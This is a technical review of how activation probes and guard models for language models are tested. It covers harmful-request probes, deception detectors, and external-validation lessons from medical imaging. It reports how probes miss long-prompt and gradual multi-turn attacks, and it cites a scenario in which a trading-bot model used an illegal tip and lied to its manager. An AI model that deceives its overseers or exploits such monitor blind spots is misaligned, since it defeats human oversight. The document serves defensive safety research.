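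The format of a probe's training data can affect how well the probe works. Von Klinski and colleagues trained one probe on bare true and false statements about cities and translations, and another on the same statements placed in a chat. When tested on chat conversations, the first had an AUC of 0.628 and the second 0.899. The second probe also used activations from a different token, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

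### Long inputs and gradual attacks on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but not on long prompts. The training data included harmless security questions, such as how a famous data breach happened, so that the topic alone wouldn't predict the label. To test the probes on long prompts, they surrounded requests with code, producing prompts of up to about a million tokens. Other tests used conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns.

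| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Gradual attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Learned weighting of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Learned weighting, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
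| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Suppose each of 20 harmful tokens scores 3 and each harmless token scores −0.1. The harmful passage alone averages 3, but adding a million harmless tokens brings the average to almost exactly −0.1. Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but it gives a long prompt more chances to raise a false alarm, as cutting a document into pieces does for a guard model. One probe that combined 20 separate maxima missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

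The probe design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study takes a learned weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. It did almost as well on long prompts as a probe trained on them at 22 times the cost.

The selected probe missed about a quarter of gradual attacks, even though the training data included similar conversations. The results on harmless security conversations are less certain, because the reported percentages are all consistent with a test set of just 61 conversations, in which case 11.5% would mean seven false alarms. The selected probe also missed 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, compared with 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

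Kramár and colleagues also tested the selected probe in combination with Flash, which classified only the requests whose probe scores fell in the uncertain middle range. When Flash handled 8% of requests, the combination had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although most of the error bars overlap. But if a shortcut leads the probe to score an attack as clearly harmless, the request never reaches Flash.

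### Teaching a probe to recognise lies

A reviewer can usually judge from the text whether a request is harmful, but whether a model is lying also depends on what it "believes", meaning roughly what it would say if it had no reason to mislead. Researchers therefore often produce training examples by telling a model to lie or to play a liar, and a probe trained on these examples may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lying.

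Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained one probe on the same true scientific facts placed after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, so the instruction alone determined the label. They trained another on short scenarios in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

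They then tested their probes on deception that nobody had requested, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes. In one scenario, a model acting as a trading bot used an illegal tip and could then lie about it to its manager. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) credits this work with showing that simple probes can generalise from factual falsehoods to such scenarios. This is evidence for the probes, because a probe that recognised only the words of an instruction should have failed.

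Von Klinski and colleagues designed a test to separate the effect of lying from the effect of the prompt. They had three language models answer about 1,500 factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who would get the answer wrong, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first scored each answer after the prompt that produced it. Every true answer therefore followed the assistant's prompt and every false answer followed a character's prompt, so a rule based only on the prompt would have an AUC of 1. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt, where the same rule would have an AUC of 0.5.

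Another test put truth in conflict with following instructions. The researchers asked the model to do a sum and put the answer in square brackets, then supplied a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked the wrong answer as more truthful.

| Difference between honest and dishonest training examples | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Obedience test |
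|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instruction, followed by the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Character's reason to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Reply only, after the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Truth of a simple statement in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truth of a statement, with some true answers disobeying the prompt | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

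The two probes trained on opposing instructions fell below chance when both answers followed the same prompt. The performance of the other two, whose training prompts gave no clue to the label, hardly changed. This is consistent with the first two having relied on the prompt, but the probes also differ in their training topics and in the tokens they read.

The obedience test is harder to interpret. The probe trained on different replies to the same prompt scored worst on it, at 0.032, yet it did well on the characters' answers, where the truth also went against the prompt. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. That probe must have been relying on some other misleading feature.

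The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They added training questions on which the prompt ordered a wrong answer, supplied both the right and the wrong answer, and labelled each by its truth. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because they built the training data to break the link between obeying the prompt and answering truthfully. Its results on the characters are better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. Its AUC there stayed at 0.90 or above on all three models.

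*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) also found that the choice of instruction pair used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. A single general probe raised the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception after seeing the results would have raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit, because a developer must choose probes in advance.

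### Disagreement over the right label

*Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind claims about misaligned AI, tests deception probes on harmless falsehoods such as sarcasm, an actor's rehearsed lines and the translation of a deceptive sentence. The probes often flagged these as deceptive. The test also counts a "medieval peasant" who gets a fact wrong as honest, because the character doesn't know better.

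Von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's wrong answer as a lie, because the user receives the same false information whatever the reason for it. An alarm on such an answer is therefore a correct detection in their study and a false positive in the other. Both labels are defensible, and which one a developer needs depends on whether the monitor is meant to catch any false information or only an intention to mislead.

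*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that intention is much harder to label. A model may give a false answer as a trained reflex, much as an opossum plays dead, without planning to change anyone's beliefs. It may also treat a test as fiction. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a scenario about a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president, it described the agent's posture and facial expression as if writing a story. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in the test set, it often named an AI safety researcher.

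A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, so it may not have been lying. In a different test, a user planning a biological weapon asked a multiple-choice question and allowed only a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 often chose a wrong letter, which looks like deception, but then explained that it had done so to obstruct the user.

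Researchers can train a model to lie about a known fact, but then they have to show that it still "believes" the fact. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, present evidence that some models trained this way may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones, but argue that nobody has enough reliable examples of strategic deception to check.

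### Training on another model's words

Developers often train a probe on text that the monitored model didn't write, because such text is easier to collect. The model's activations when it processes this text may differ from its activations when it writes its own.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this with probes that flag deceptive replies so that more careful reviewers can check them before they are used in training. When the training and test replies came from the same collection of replies written by people and other models, the AUC exceeded 0.98. At a threshold that caught 90% of deceptive replies, false alarms stayed below 3% for all but the smallest models.

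They then applied such a probe to replies from the monitored model itself. With Llama 8B and thresholds set to catch nearly all deception, it flagged more than half of the truthful replies. Training the probe on the model's own replies reduced false alarms. Probes trained on a different honesty dataset worked fairly well for Llama, but for Qwen models they flagged over 30% of truthful replies at the 90% setting.

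A larger problem was that the probes often failed to detect deception when the model hadn't been told to deceive. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how often a probe scored the deceptive reply in a pair higher than the truthful one. It did so almost every time when a prompt had told the model to deceive, but only about half the time, or slightly more, when the deception was spontaneous. Training the probes on the model's own replies didn't solve this.

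That result is tentative because the sample of spontaneous deception was small and some of its labels look doubtful. In one published pair, about explosives hidden in donated goods, the reply labelled deceptive reveals the same audit finding as the truthful reply. No probe could reliably separate equally honest replies. Even so, near-perfect detection of instructed lies is clearly a poor guide to how well a probe will detect spontaneous ones.

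### Probes with few real examples

Real examples of serious misbehaviour may be rare. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether a handful is enough to train probes that detect spam and dishonest answers. They used one to ten positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or hundreds more. For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty.

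The experiments used one layer per model and left out examples that the model itself got wrong when asked directly. The test data came from the same datasets as the training examples, except for one additional collection of spam. On that collection, the extra negatives raised the AUC by only 0.012 and slightly lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate. The extra negatives therefore help a probe when examples are scarce, but there is little sign that they help it with data from a new source.

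Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more positive examples. Doubling the number this way helped about as much as doubling it with real examples. Multiplying it by ten or twenty hurt performance, apparently because the probes began to learn the language model's style.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) studied probes trained entirely on generated conversations. Checkervarty changed what the probe had to detect and kept the probe design, the four text generators and the test procedure the same. With 80 examples on Gemma 3 27B, probes for high-stakes situations and harmful replies came within a few hundredths of their final AUC. Probes for replies that follow the user's instructions needed several hundred examples.

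The difference lay mainly in how well one kind of conversation prepared a probe for the others. Within any single kind, about ten examples usually gave half the possible improvement. Let K be the number of kinds and T the average AUC when a probe trains on one kind and is tested on the rest. Checkervarty estimates that a mixed training set needs

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a set of the right kind alone. For following instructions, K = 6 and T = 0.80, so R is 3. For high-stakes situations, K = 4 and T = 0.98, so R is about 1.1. The measured values were about 5 and 1, so the formula is only a rough guide, but a developer can calculate it before seeing any real traffic.

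Three of the four tests of harmful replies paired a harmful and a harmless reply to the same message, so a probe couldn't separate the replies by topic. The probes' average AUC was at least 0.93 on each of these three. In one of them, however, the harmless reply was a standard refusal, so a probe could succeed by detecting refusals instead of harm. The generators also worked from descriptions of the kinds of conversation in the tests. Without those descriptions, the average AUC for following instructions was only 0.71, even with 590 examples.

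### Probes on new attacks and new models

David and Fomin improved a probe's detection of malicious prompts from datasets left out of training by adding a request to classify the message. They changed only the added text, not the probe or its training data. The request raised the AUC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. A neutral instruction can also change the activations, so it is a fairer comparison than no added text. Requests to classify still beat neutral instructions in 38 of 52 comparisons.

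The average combines very different results across datasets. On Llama, the neutral instruction to read carefully helped with two datasets but cut the AUC on a third from 0.83 to 0.63. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself, and they cite Wang and colleagues' evidence that similar probes can learn trigger words and instruction patterns.

A standard probe works on only one model, because another model's activations have a different length or arrangement. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, got around this by running the same reference examples, or anchors, through every model. They joined an input's activations from all layers into one long list, g(x), and measured its angle to the corresponding list for each anchor a_i:

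r_i = arccos[ g(x) · g(a_i) / (|g(x)| |g(a_i)|) ].

With 600 anchors, each input is represented by 600 angles in every model, so a probe trained on one model's angles can be applied to another's. Bakker and Louizos froze the probe and used no labels from the new model. The table shows the probe's AUC for detecting unsafe responses to prompts from two public datasets.

| Model monitored | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
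|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Another model from the original group of six | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Probes transferred fairly well between models in the original group, but results on the three outside models ranged from good to barely better than chance. Those models gave unsafe responses to only 1.0% to 4.8% of the BeaverTails prompts, perhaps two to ten cases in a test set of 200, so these results are very uncertain. Probes that predicted correct answers to trivia questions lost much less performance when transferred to the same outside models.

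The labels in the safety test came from LlamaGuard3-8B, one of the guards that Feng and colleagues tested with added refusals. A probe trained on that guard's labels can learn to repeat the guard's mistakes, which will count as correct if the test labels come from the same guard.

### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations in words instead of giving a single score, which may help a reviewer understand what triggered an alarm. But such a tool is itself a trained model, and its description can be wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that one such tool improved when part of its training text came from the monitored model's own reasoning instead of web pages. Its average chance-adjusted score over three training runs rose from 0.244 to 0.274. This small gain is consistent with Hollinsworth and colleagues' finding that probes work better on a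 model's own replies when they are trained on such replies.

Anthropic said in December 2026 that tools of this kind support monitors it runs in production but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

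## Testing on data from other sources

An external test runs a classifier on data from sources that were not used to train it. It catches many, but not all, of the faults that internal tests miss, and it can also make a sound classifier look bad.

### Freezing the classifier and its threshold

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to run an external test on a model that estimates a patient's risk. The tester applies the model to new patients as its developers specified it, then compares its predictions with what happened to them. The tester does not refit the model to the new data, because that would produce a different model. For a classifier that raises alarms, the threshold should stay fixed too. Testers who choose a new threshold after seeing the scores on outside data are tuning the classifier to that data, so their error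 rates will probably be too favourable.

The new data should resemble the setting where people will use the model and include only the information the model would have when it makes its prediction. A model meant for use before an operation can't rely on measurements made during it. Similarly, if an output monitor has to stop harmful responses partway through, testers should give it partial responses.

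The outside data may come from another period, another place or another setting, such as a clinic instead of a hospital ward. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models for gallbladder surgery, points out that a test on a random split of data from one source is internal, even when researchers call it external. Testing on several kinds of outside data is better than testing on one. In *Application of symmetry evaluation to deep learning algorithm in detection of mastoiditis*, a network that detects mastoiditis, an infection of the bone behind the ear, had an AUC of 0.861 on X-rays from a different period and 0.845 on X-rays from a different place.

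For each source, the tester reports discrimination, calibration and the errors at the fixed threshold. Discrimination is how well the scores rank positives above negatives, which AUC measures. Calibration is whether the scores match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts scoring 0.8 are harmful. A simple check divides the observed number of positives by the number the scores predict:

O/E = Σ y_i / Σ p_i,

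where y_i is the label of example i and p_i its score. A ratio above 1 means that the scores are too low on average.

Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, developed on 2,188 patients and tested on 38,642 others. Its AUC was 0.81 and its O/E was 1.01, which is almost perfect, but it overestimated the risk for patients whose predicted risk was above 20%. Because a single ratio can hide such errors, Riley and colleagues recommend plotting observed against predicted risk over the whole range. Calibration also matters for the two-stage monitors described earlier, because a shift in the first classifier's scores changes which requests reach the second.

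### How much clinical classifiers lose

In the RAISE review, published in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022) examined 535 studies of deep learning in radiology from 2015 to 2019. They could compare internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance was 6% lower on external data on average, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Seventeen of the 77 (22%) lost more than 10%. The average combines different measures and tasks, such as outlining organs and recognising disease.

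A review published a month later, *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), covered only diagnosis and found a similar pattern. Of the 86 algorithms compared, 70 (81%) did worse on outside data. Forty-two (49%) lost at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 21 (24%) lost at least 0.10. None of the study characteristics examined was associated with the size of the loss, so a developer could not have used them to predict it without testing on outside data.

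The true losses may be larger. Kelly and colleagues suspect that researchers publish good external results more readily than bad ones, and only 31% of the studies in their review used external data. Gao, in *Exploring Model Generalizability*, puts the share in the other review at 1.4% (83 of 6,018 papers). That figure is probably so much lower because the 6,018 include papers that the reviewers excluded for other reasons.

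Results vary widely in more recent reviews. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) examined 264 studies with a median reported accuracy of 95.3%. Only 20 tested a model on independent data, and ten of those gave figures that could be compared. Performance fell on the independent data in eight of the ten and rose in two. Seven of the ten appear here.

| Data | Measure | Internal | External |
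|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Brain waves | Accuracy | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Several types combined | Accuracy | 97.5% | 96.2% and 95.8% |
| Brain waves | Accuracy | 99.4% | 95.3% |
| Brain scans | Accuracy | 96% | 67% |
| Spinal fluid | AUC | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Voice | AUC | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The 67% is based on 40 scans, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 52% to 80%. Even 80% is far below 96%, so the fall is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

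*Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports an average sensitivity of 92% in studies with only internal tests and 90% in studies with external tests. But the 95% prediction interval for the external result, the range in which a new study's sensitivity would probably fall, is 32% to 99%. A hospital considering one of these models would therefore learn little from the 90% average.

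Calibration gets much less attention than ranking. *Before Sepsis Strikes* reviewed 45 studies of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, and only nine of them explicitly analysed calibration.

### Four collections of chest X-rays

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, combined external tests with a source classifier and a check of the labels. They used four public collections: CheXpert (from California), MIMIC-CXR (from Boston), PadChest (from a hospital in Spain) and the NIH's collection. They trained seven kinds of network on each collection and tested every network on all four. They kept only X-rays taken from back to front, so that differences in patient position would not explain the results.

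The table gives the AUCs of DenseNet-161 networks, averaged over five findings and the label "no finding". The internal results are on the diagonal.

| Trained on | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| NIH | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

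The network trained on PadChest kept much of its performance on the NIH's images but lost most of it on MIMIC-CXR. A developer who tested it on only one of those collections would have reached a very different conclusion depending on which they chose.

Rafferty and colleagues set each network's thresholds on its own collection and did not adjust them afterwards. Another network, ResNet50, had a sensitivity of 81% and a false positive rate of 24% on the NIH's images. On MIMIC-CXR its sensitivity rose to 99.9%, but so did its false positive rate, because it assigned almost every finding to almost every image. Its AUC there was 0.664, so it could still rank the images to some extent, but its thresholds no longer usefully separated images with a finding from those without it.

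Their source classifier recognised the right collection with a sensitivity of 98.5%. They suggest that networks may exploit differences between collections instead of learning to recognise disease. In this experiment, however, each disease network trained on a single collection, so the collection could not predict the label. The networks may still have used shortcuts within a collection, such as medical devices.

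Some of the external AUCs are also suspiciously low. A score near 0.5 means a network could no longer detect even a clearly enlarged heart, whereas Zech and colleagues' networks, each trained at a single hospital, still had AUCs of about 0.70 to 0.76 at unfamiliar hospitals. The public collections were resized and contrast-adjusted differently before release, which may account for much of the loss.

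For the label check, two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images for each label. They agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels overall, and with 15% to 45% of the pneumonia labels. Sampling each label equally makes the labels look less accurate than they are across the full datasets, because the radiologists usually accepted "no finding", the most common label. Weighting their answers by how common each label is in the study's MIMIC-CXR images raises agreement for that dataset to about 70%.

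The fault lay mostly in the software that turned written reports into labels. In CheXpert, the original report supported a radiologist's correction for 64 of the 70 disputed images. One MIMIC-CXR report describes an X-ray taken "to evaluate for pneumonia" and concludes that there is no sign of it, but the software labelled the image as pneumonia. The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about one image in five, so some of these cases have no clear answer.

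### When a classifier with a shortcut passes

An external test can detect a shortcut only if the shortcut works less well on the outside data. As noted earlier, chest drains can still help a network at a new hospital. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues describe a COVID-19 study in which networks had learned the position in which patients were scanned. Its researchers concluded that external data were not sufficient to ensure reliability. Refusals create the same difficulty for output guards. If a new dataset also gets its safe responses from a model that refuses, a guard that relies on refusals will still do well on it.

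A test with few positives may also miss a serious drop in sensitivity. If a guard catches 18 of 20 harmful responses from a new source, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Catching 180 of 200 narrows the interval to between 85% and 93%. Adding thousands of harmless responses wouldn't narrow it, because sensitivity depends only on the harmful ones. The total size of a test set can therefore be misleading, as it was with the Indiana X-rays.

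When training and test data are labelled in the same way, they can share errors that the test won't reveal. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert come from different hospitals, but the same software labelled both. If that software often reads a request to check for pneumonia as a diagnosis, a network could learn to recognise the kind of patient doctors send for that check and still score well at both hospitals. The same problem could affect the probes trained and tested on LlamaGuard3-8B's verdicts. Testers can avoid it by having people label part of the outside data without seeing the automatic labels.

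### When a sound classifier fails

A classifier can lose sensitivity because the cases at a new source are harder. Suppose a network catches 95% of large pneumonias and 60% of faint ones, wherever it is used. If 80% of the cases at one hospital are large, its sensitivity there is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%.

At a hospital where only 30% of cases are large, sensitivity is 70.5%, even though the network is no worse at recognising either kind. To check for this, a tester can measure sensitivity separately for each kind of case at the new hospital and average the results using the old hospital's proportions. If the average is close to the old hospital's 88%, the different mix of cases explains the fall. The network would still miss 29.5% of cases at the new hospital, so the lower sensitivity still matters there.

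The new source may also define the positive class differently. *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (2020) describes tests of two networks for recognising COVID-19 in chest X-rays, both with reported accuracies of about 93%. Their performance fell sharply on X-rays from the Emory dataset, whose labels came from laboratory tests for the virus. Some infected patients in that dataset had normal X-rays, so even a network that recognised every visible sign of the disease would have missed those patients. The networks had also trained on narrow datasets, so the labels probably explain only part of the fall.

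Definitions vary even more in AI safety, because harm depends on a written policy. If a guard's policy allows violent fiction but a new dataset labels it harmful, the guard will score worse the more closely it follows its policy. If violent fiction makes up 10% of the dataset's harmful examples, a guard that applied its policy perfectly would have a sensitivity of 90%.

The remedy is to relabel a random sample under the guard's own policy, including cases the guard appeared to get right. The developers of HaloGuard 2.0 reviewed only its apparent errors. Such a review can reclassify errors as successes but not successes as errors, so the corrected score will be too high.

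### Choosing what to hold out

A safety classifier can learn shortcuts from several aspects of its training data, and a test can reveal a shortcut only if the relevant aspect differs between the training and test data. Fomin points out that TaskTracker, an earlier detector that also reads activations, was tested on types of attack it hadn't trained on, but they came from the same datasets as its training examples. Such a test can't show whether the detector relies on recognising the dataset. A developer should therefore hold out several aspects of the data in turn, such as the attack type and the source dataset.

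| Held out | What the test may reveal | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Reliance on its layout, topics or idea of harm | Datasets that reuse the same prompts |
| Text generator | Reliance on one language model's style | Harmful and harmless text should both come from the new generator |
| Language | A link between a language and a label | Each language needs harmless text too |
| Period | Dependence on older attacks and wording | Newer attacks may simply be harder |
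| Product | Reliance on one product's instructions or users | People must label some of its real traffic |

The sources in the last row are the closest to actual use and the hardest to obtain. (A later section covers repeated testing on a product's own traffic.)

Unlike the procedure that Riley and colleagues describe, a leave-one-source-out test evaluates a separate classifier for each source, none of which is the one the developer will release. It shows how well the training method works on a new source. To test the finished classifier, the developer needs at least one more source that nobody has used for training, choosing a threshold or comparing designs.

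A test set can stop being a fair test after only a few design comparisons. Fomin tried reading the activations at two tokens. The later token raised accuracy from 43% to 65% on one left-out dataset but lowered it from 71% to 29% on another. A developer who picked the better token for each dataset after seeing these results could report 65% and 71%, although no single design achieved both. Fomin used the same layer and token for every dataset in the main results.

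### Removing near-duplicates

Holding out a source does little good if copies of its examples remain in the training data. Medicine has a similar problem with repeated images of one patient. Pinto Neto and Pinho cite a study of brain scans in which slices from the same person appeared in both the training and test sets. This inflated accuracy by about 26 percentage points. When each person's slices were kept in the same set, accuracy was only about 67%.

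Prompts also come in families. People copy a successful jailbreak and change only the request at the end, and collectors republish the same prompts under new names. A developer can find many of these copies by breaking each prompt into overlapping sequences of five words. If A and B are the sets of sequences in two prompts, their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the share of all their sequences that appear in both. Two 40-word prompts that differ only in the last five words have 36 sequences each and share 31 of them, so J = 31/41, or 0.76. A cut-off of 0.7 would put them in the same family. The developer then keeps each family entirely in training or entirely in the test.

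This method misses paraphrases and translations, so records of where each prompt came from are useful. If a language model produced ten versions of one prompt, all ten belong in the same group. The harmful and harmless halves of a matched pair also belong in the same group. Deleting one half because it resembles the other would restore the imbalance the pair was meant to remove.

Even a careful developer may be unable to remove every copy of public benchmarks from a guard's training data, because the guard starts from a language model that may already have been trained on them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that ten guard models all did worse on newly written prompts than on public benchmarks, though the new prompts were also written to be difficult.

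### Sources with only one label

Datasets with only harmful or only harmless text cause problems in testing as well as in training. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a prompt classifier whose developers set aside three collections of harmful prompts for testing, with 968, 800 and 800 examples. One collection is in Bengali. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have perfect sensitivity on all three, and one that flagged only Bengali prompts would have perfect sensitivity on the Bengali collection. The test needs harmless Bengali prompts to rule out the possibility that the classifier is flagging the language instead of the harm.

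The same gap occurs in medicine. One of the Parkinson's models in Pinto Neto and Pinho's review had an independent test set of 28 people who all had the disease. The test could measure how many patients the model correctly identified, but not how many healthy people it would have misdiagnosed.

If a source contains only harmful text, a developer should report sensitivity and leave out accuracy and AUC. If it contains only harmless text, the developer should report the false positive rate. Combining the two kinds of source to calculate an AUC is risky, because they usually differ in more than harmfulness. If the harmful prompts are long role-plays and the harmless ones are short everyday questions, a classifier that measured only length would get an excellent AUC. It is better to collect harmless text that matches the harmful source in language, length and format, such as role-plays that ask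 for nothing dangerous.

Easy sources can also distort an average. Fomin's probe did almost perfectly on some entirely benign datasets whether or not it had trained on them. The near-zero drops on those datasets made the average drop look smaller. Listing each source separately, with its number of harmful and harmless examples, avoids this problem and shows a buyer which results are based on only a few examples.

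## Tests that remove or change the evidence

An external test can show that a classifier does badly on new data but not why, and a classifier that relies on a shortcut may still pass. Researchers can learn more by making a change whose effect they can predict. They can hide the organ that a diagnosis depends on, ask the classifier for a label that the image shouldn't reveal, edit one detail, or compare the classifier with a model too crude to recognise the disease. All four tests have versions for text.

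### Hiding the organ

If a network can detect lung disease in X-rays with the lungs hidden, it must be using something other than the lungs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, most studies took all their COVID-19 X-rays from one public collection and their other X-rays from elsewhere, and several reported accuracies above 90%. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) covered the centre of each X-ray with a black square that hid most of the lungs, then trained a network to identify which of four collections the image came from. Even with the largest square, its AUC for telling any two collections apart was between 0.93 and 0.999. A network trained to detect COVID-19 could therefore score very well without using the lungs when the COVID-19 X-rays come from a different collection than the rest.

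Maguolo and Nanni next left one of the ordinary collections out of training and tested whether a network could separate its X-rays from the COVID-19 ones. This weakened the shortcut but did not make the test fair. The lungs were apparently still hidden, so a fair test should have given an AUC near 0.5. The AUC was 0.68 with the NIH's collection left out, 0.62 with CheXpert, and about 0.4 with a collection of children's X-rays. The children's images looked so unlike the other ordinary X-rays that the network tended to rank them as more likely to be COVID-19 than the real cases.

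Training on masked images shows what information the unmasked part contains. To find out what a finished network uses, a researcher has to train it on whole images and mask only the test images. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) did both with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest. When a rectangle around the lungs was hidden in both training and testing, the AUC was 0.74 for pneumonia and higher for the other four conditions. A radiology resident who looked at X-rays with the lungs hidden found only two of 35 conditions, one of them an enlarged heart that the mask had left visible.

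The next table shows how well networks trained on whole X-rays detected fluid around the lungs. The figures come from an earlier version of the paper, which Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) released under the same title.

| Part of the X-ray shown | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything except the lungs | 0.86 |
| The lungs only, cut to their outline | 0.47 |
| A rectangle around the lungs | 0.91 |

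Some of the 0.86 may reflect real evidence of disease, because this fluid collects in the space around the lungs, which may lie outside a mask cut to their outline. The outline of a mask also reveals the shape of whatever it hides, so Sourget and colleagues used rectangles as well.

Their second experiment exposed a shortcut that a removal test would never have revealed, because the shortcut lay in the same region as the real evidence. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, partly by examining the optic disc at the back of the eye. As one would hope, networks trained on images with the disc hidden had an AUC of only 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask, while networks that saw only the disc scored 0.78. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in the glaucoma images alone, the disc-only networks' AUC rose to 1.0. The networks were responding to the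 size of the visible area, and the size of the disc is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

In text, a tester can withhold part of what a guard normally reads. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) studied guards that read a user's request and an AI agent's steps so far, then decide whether to block its next action. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the guard, withholding the request changed none of its 3,660 verdicts, so the guard was evidently not using the request on this benchmark. That would be a fault if the same action, such as sending a payment, could be safe under one request and unsafe under another. A tester can also hide the response from an output guard. If the guard still scores well, it is judging the prompt, as the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 mostly did.

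### Predicting diet from a knee X-ray

Another test is to train a network to predict something the image should not be able to show. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Witherspoon (2025), in *Beer, beans, and medicine*, reports that they used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five sites. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

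The clinical centre where an X-ray was taken probably explains part of this. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) used the same collection to predict which centre had taken an X-ray. Their predictions were more than 95% accurate, and they found that patients differed considerably between centres. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports that the networks could also learn the year of an X-ray, and that when the researchers blocked one cue, the networks found another. Fomin suspected something similar when deleting shortcut features from a probe changed almost nothing.

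Heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a prediction, would not have exposed the problem. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* notes that the bean predictions also came with heat maps, which were spurious. Such a map can make a meaningless prediction appear to have an anatomical basis.

The label is not quite impossible to predict from anatomy, however, because beer drinking probably varies with sex, age and weight, and a knee X-ray contains some information about all three. The AUC of 0.73 may therefore come partly from anatomy that correlates with drinking beer. The experiment also doesn't show that a network trained to detect arthritis uses the same cues. It does show that a moderate AUC proves little by itself. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network, trained on data from two hospitals, also had an AUC of 0.73 on the NIH's images.

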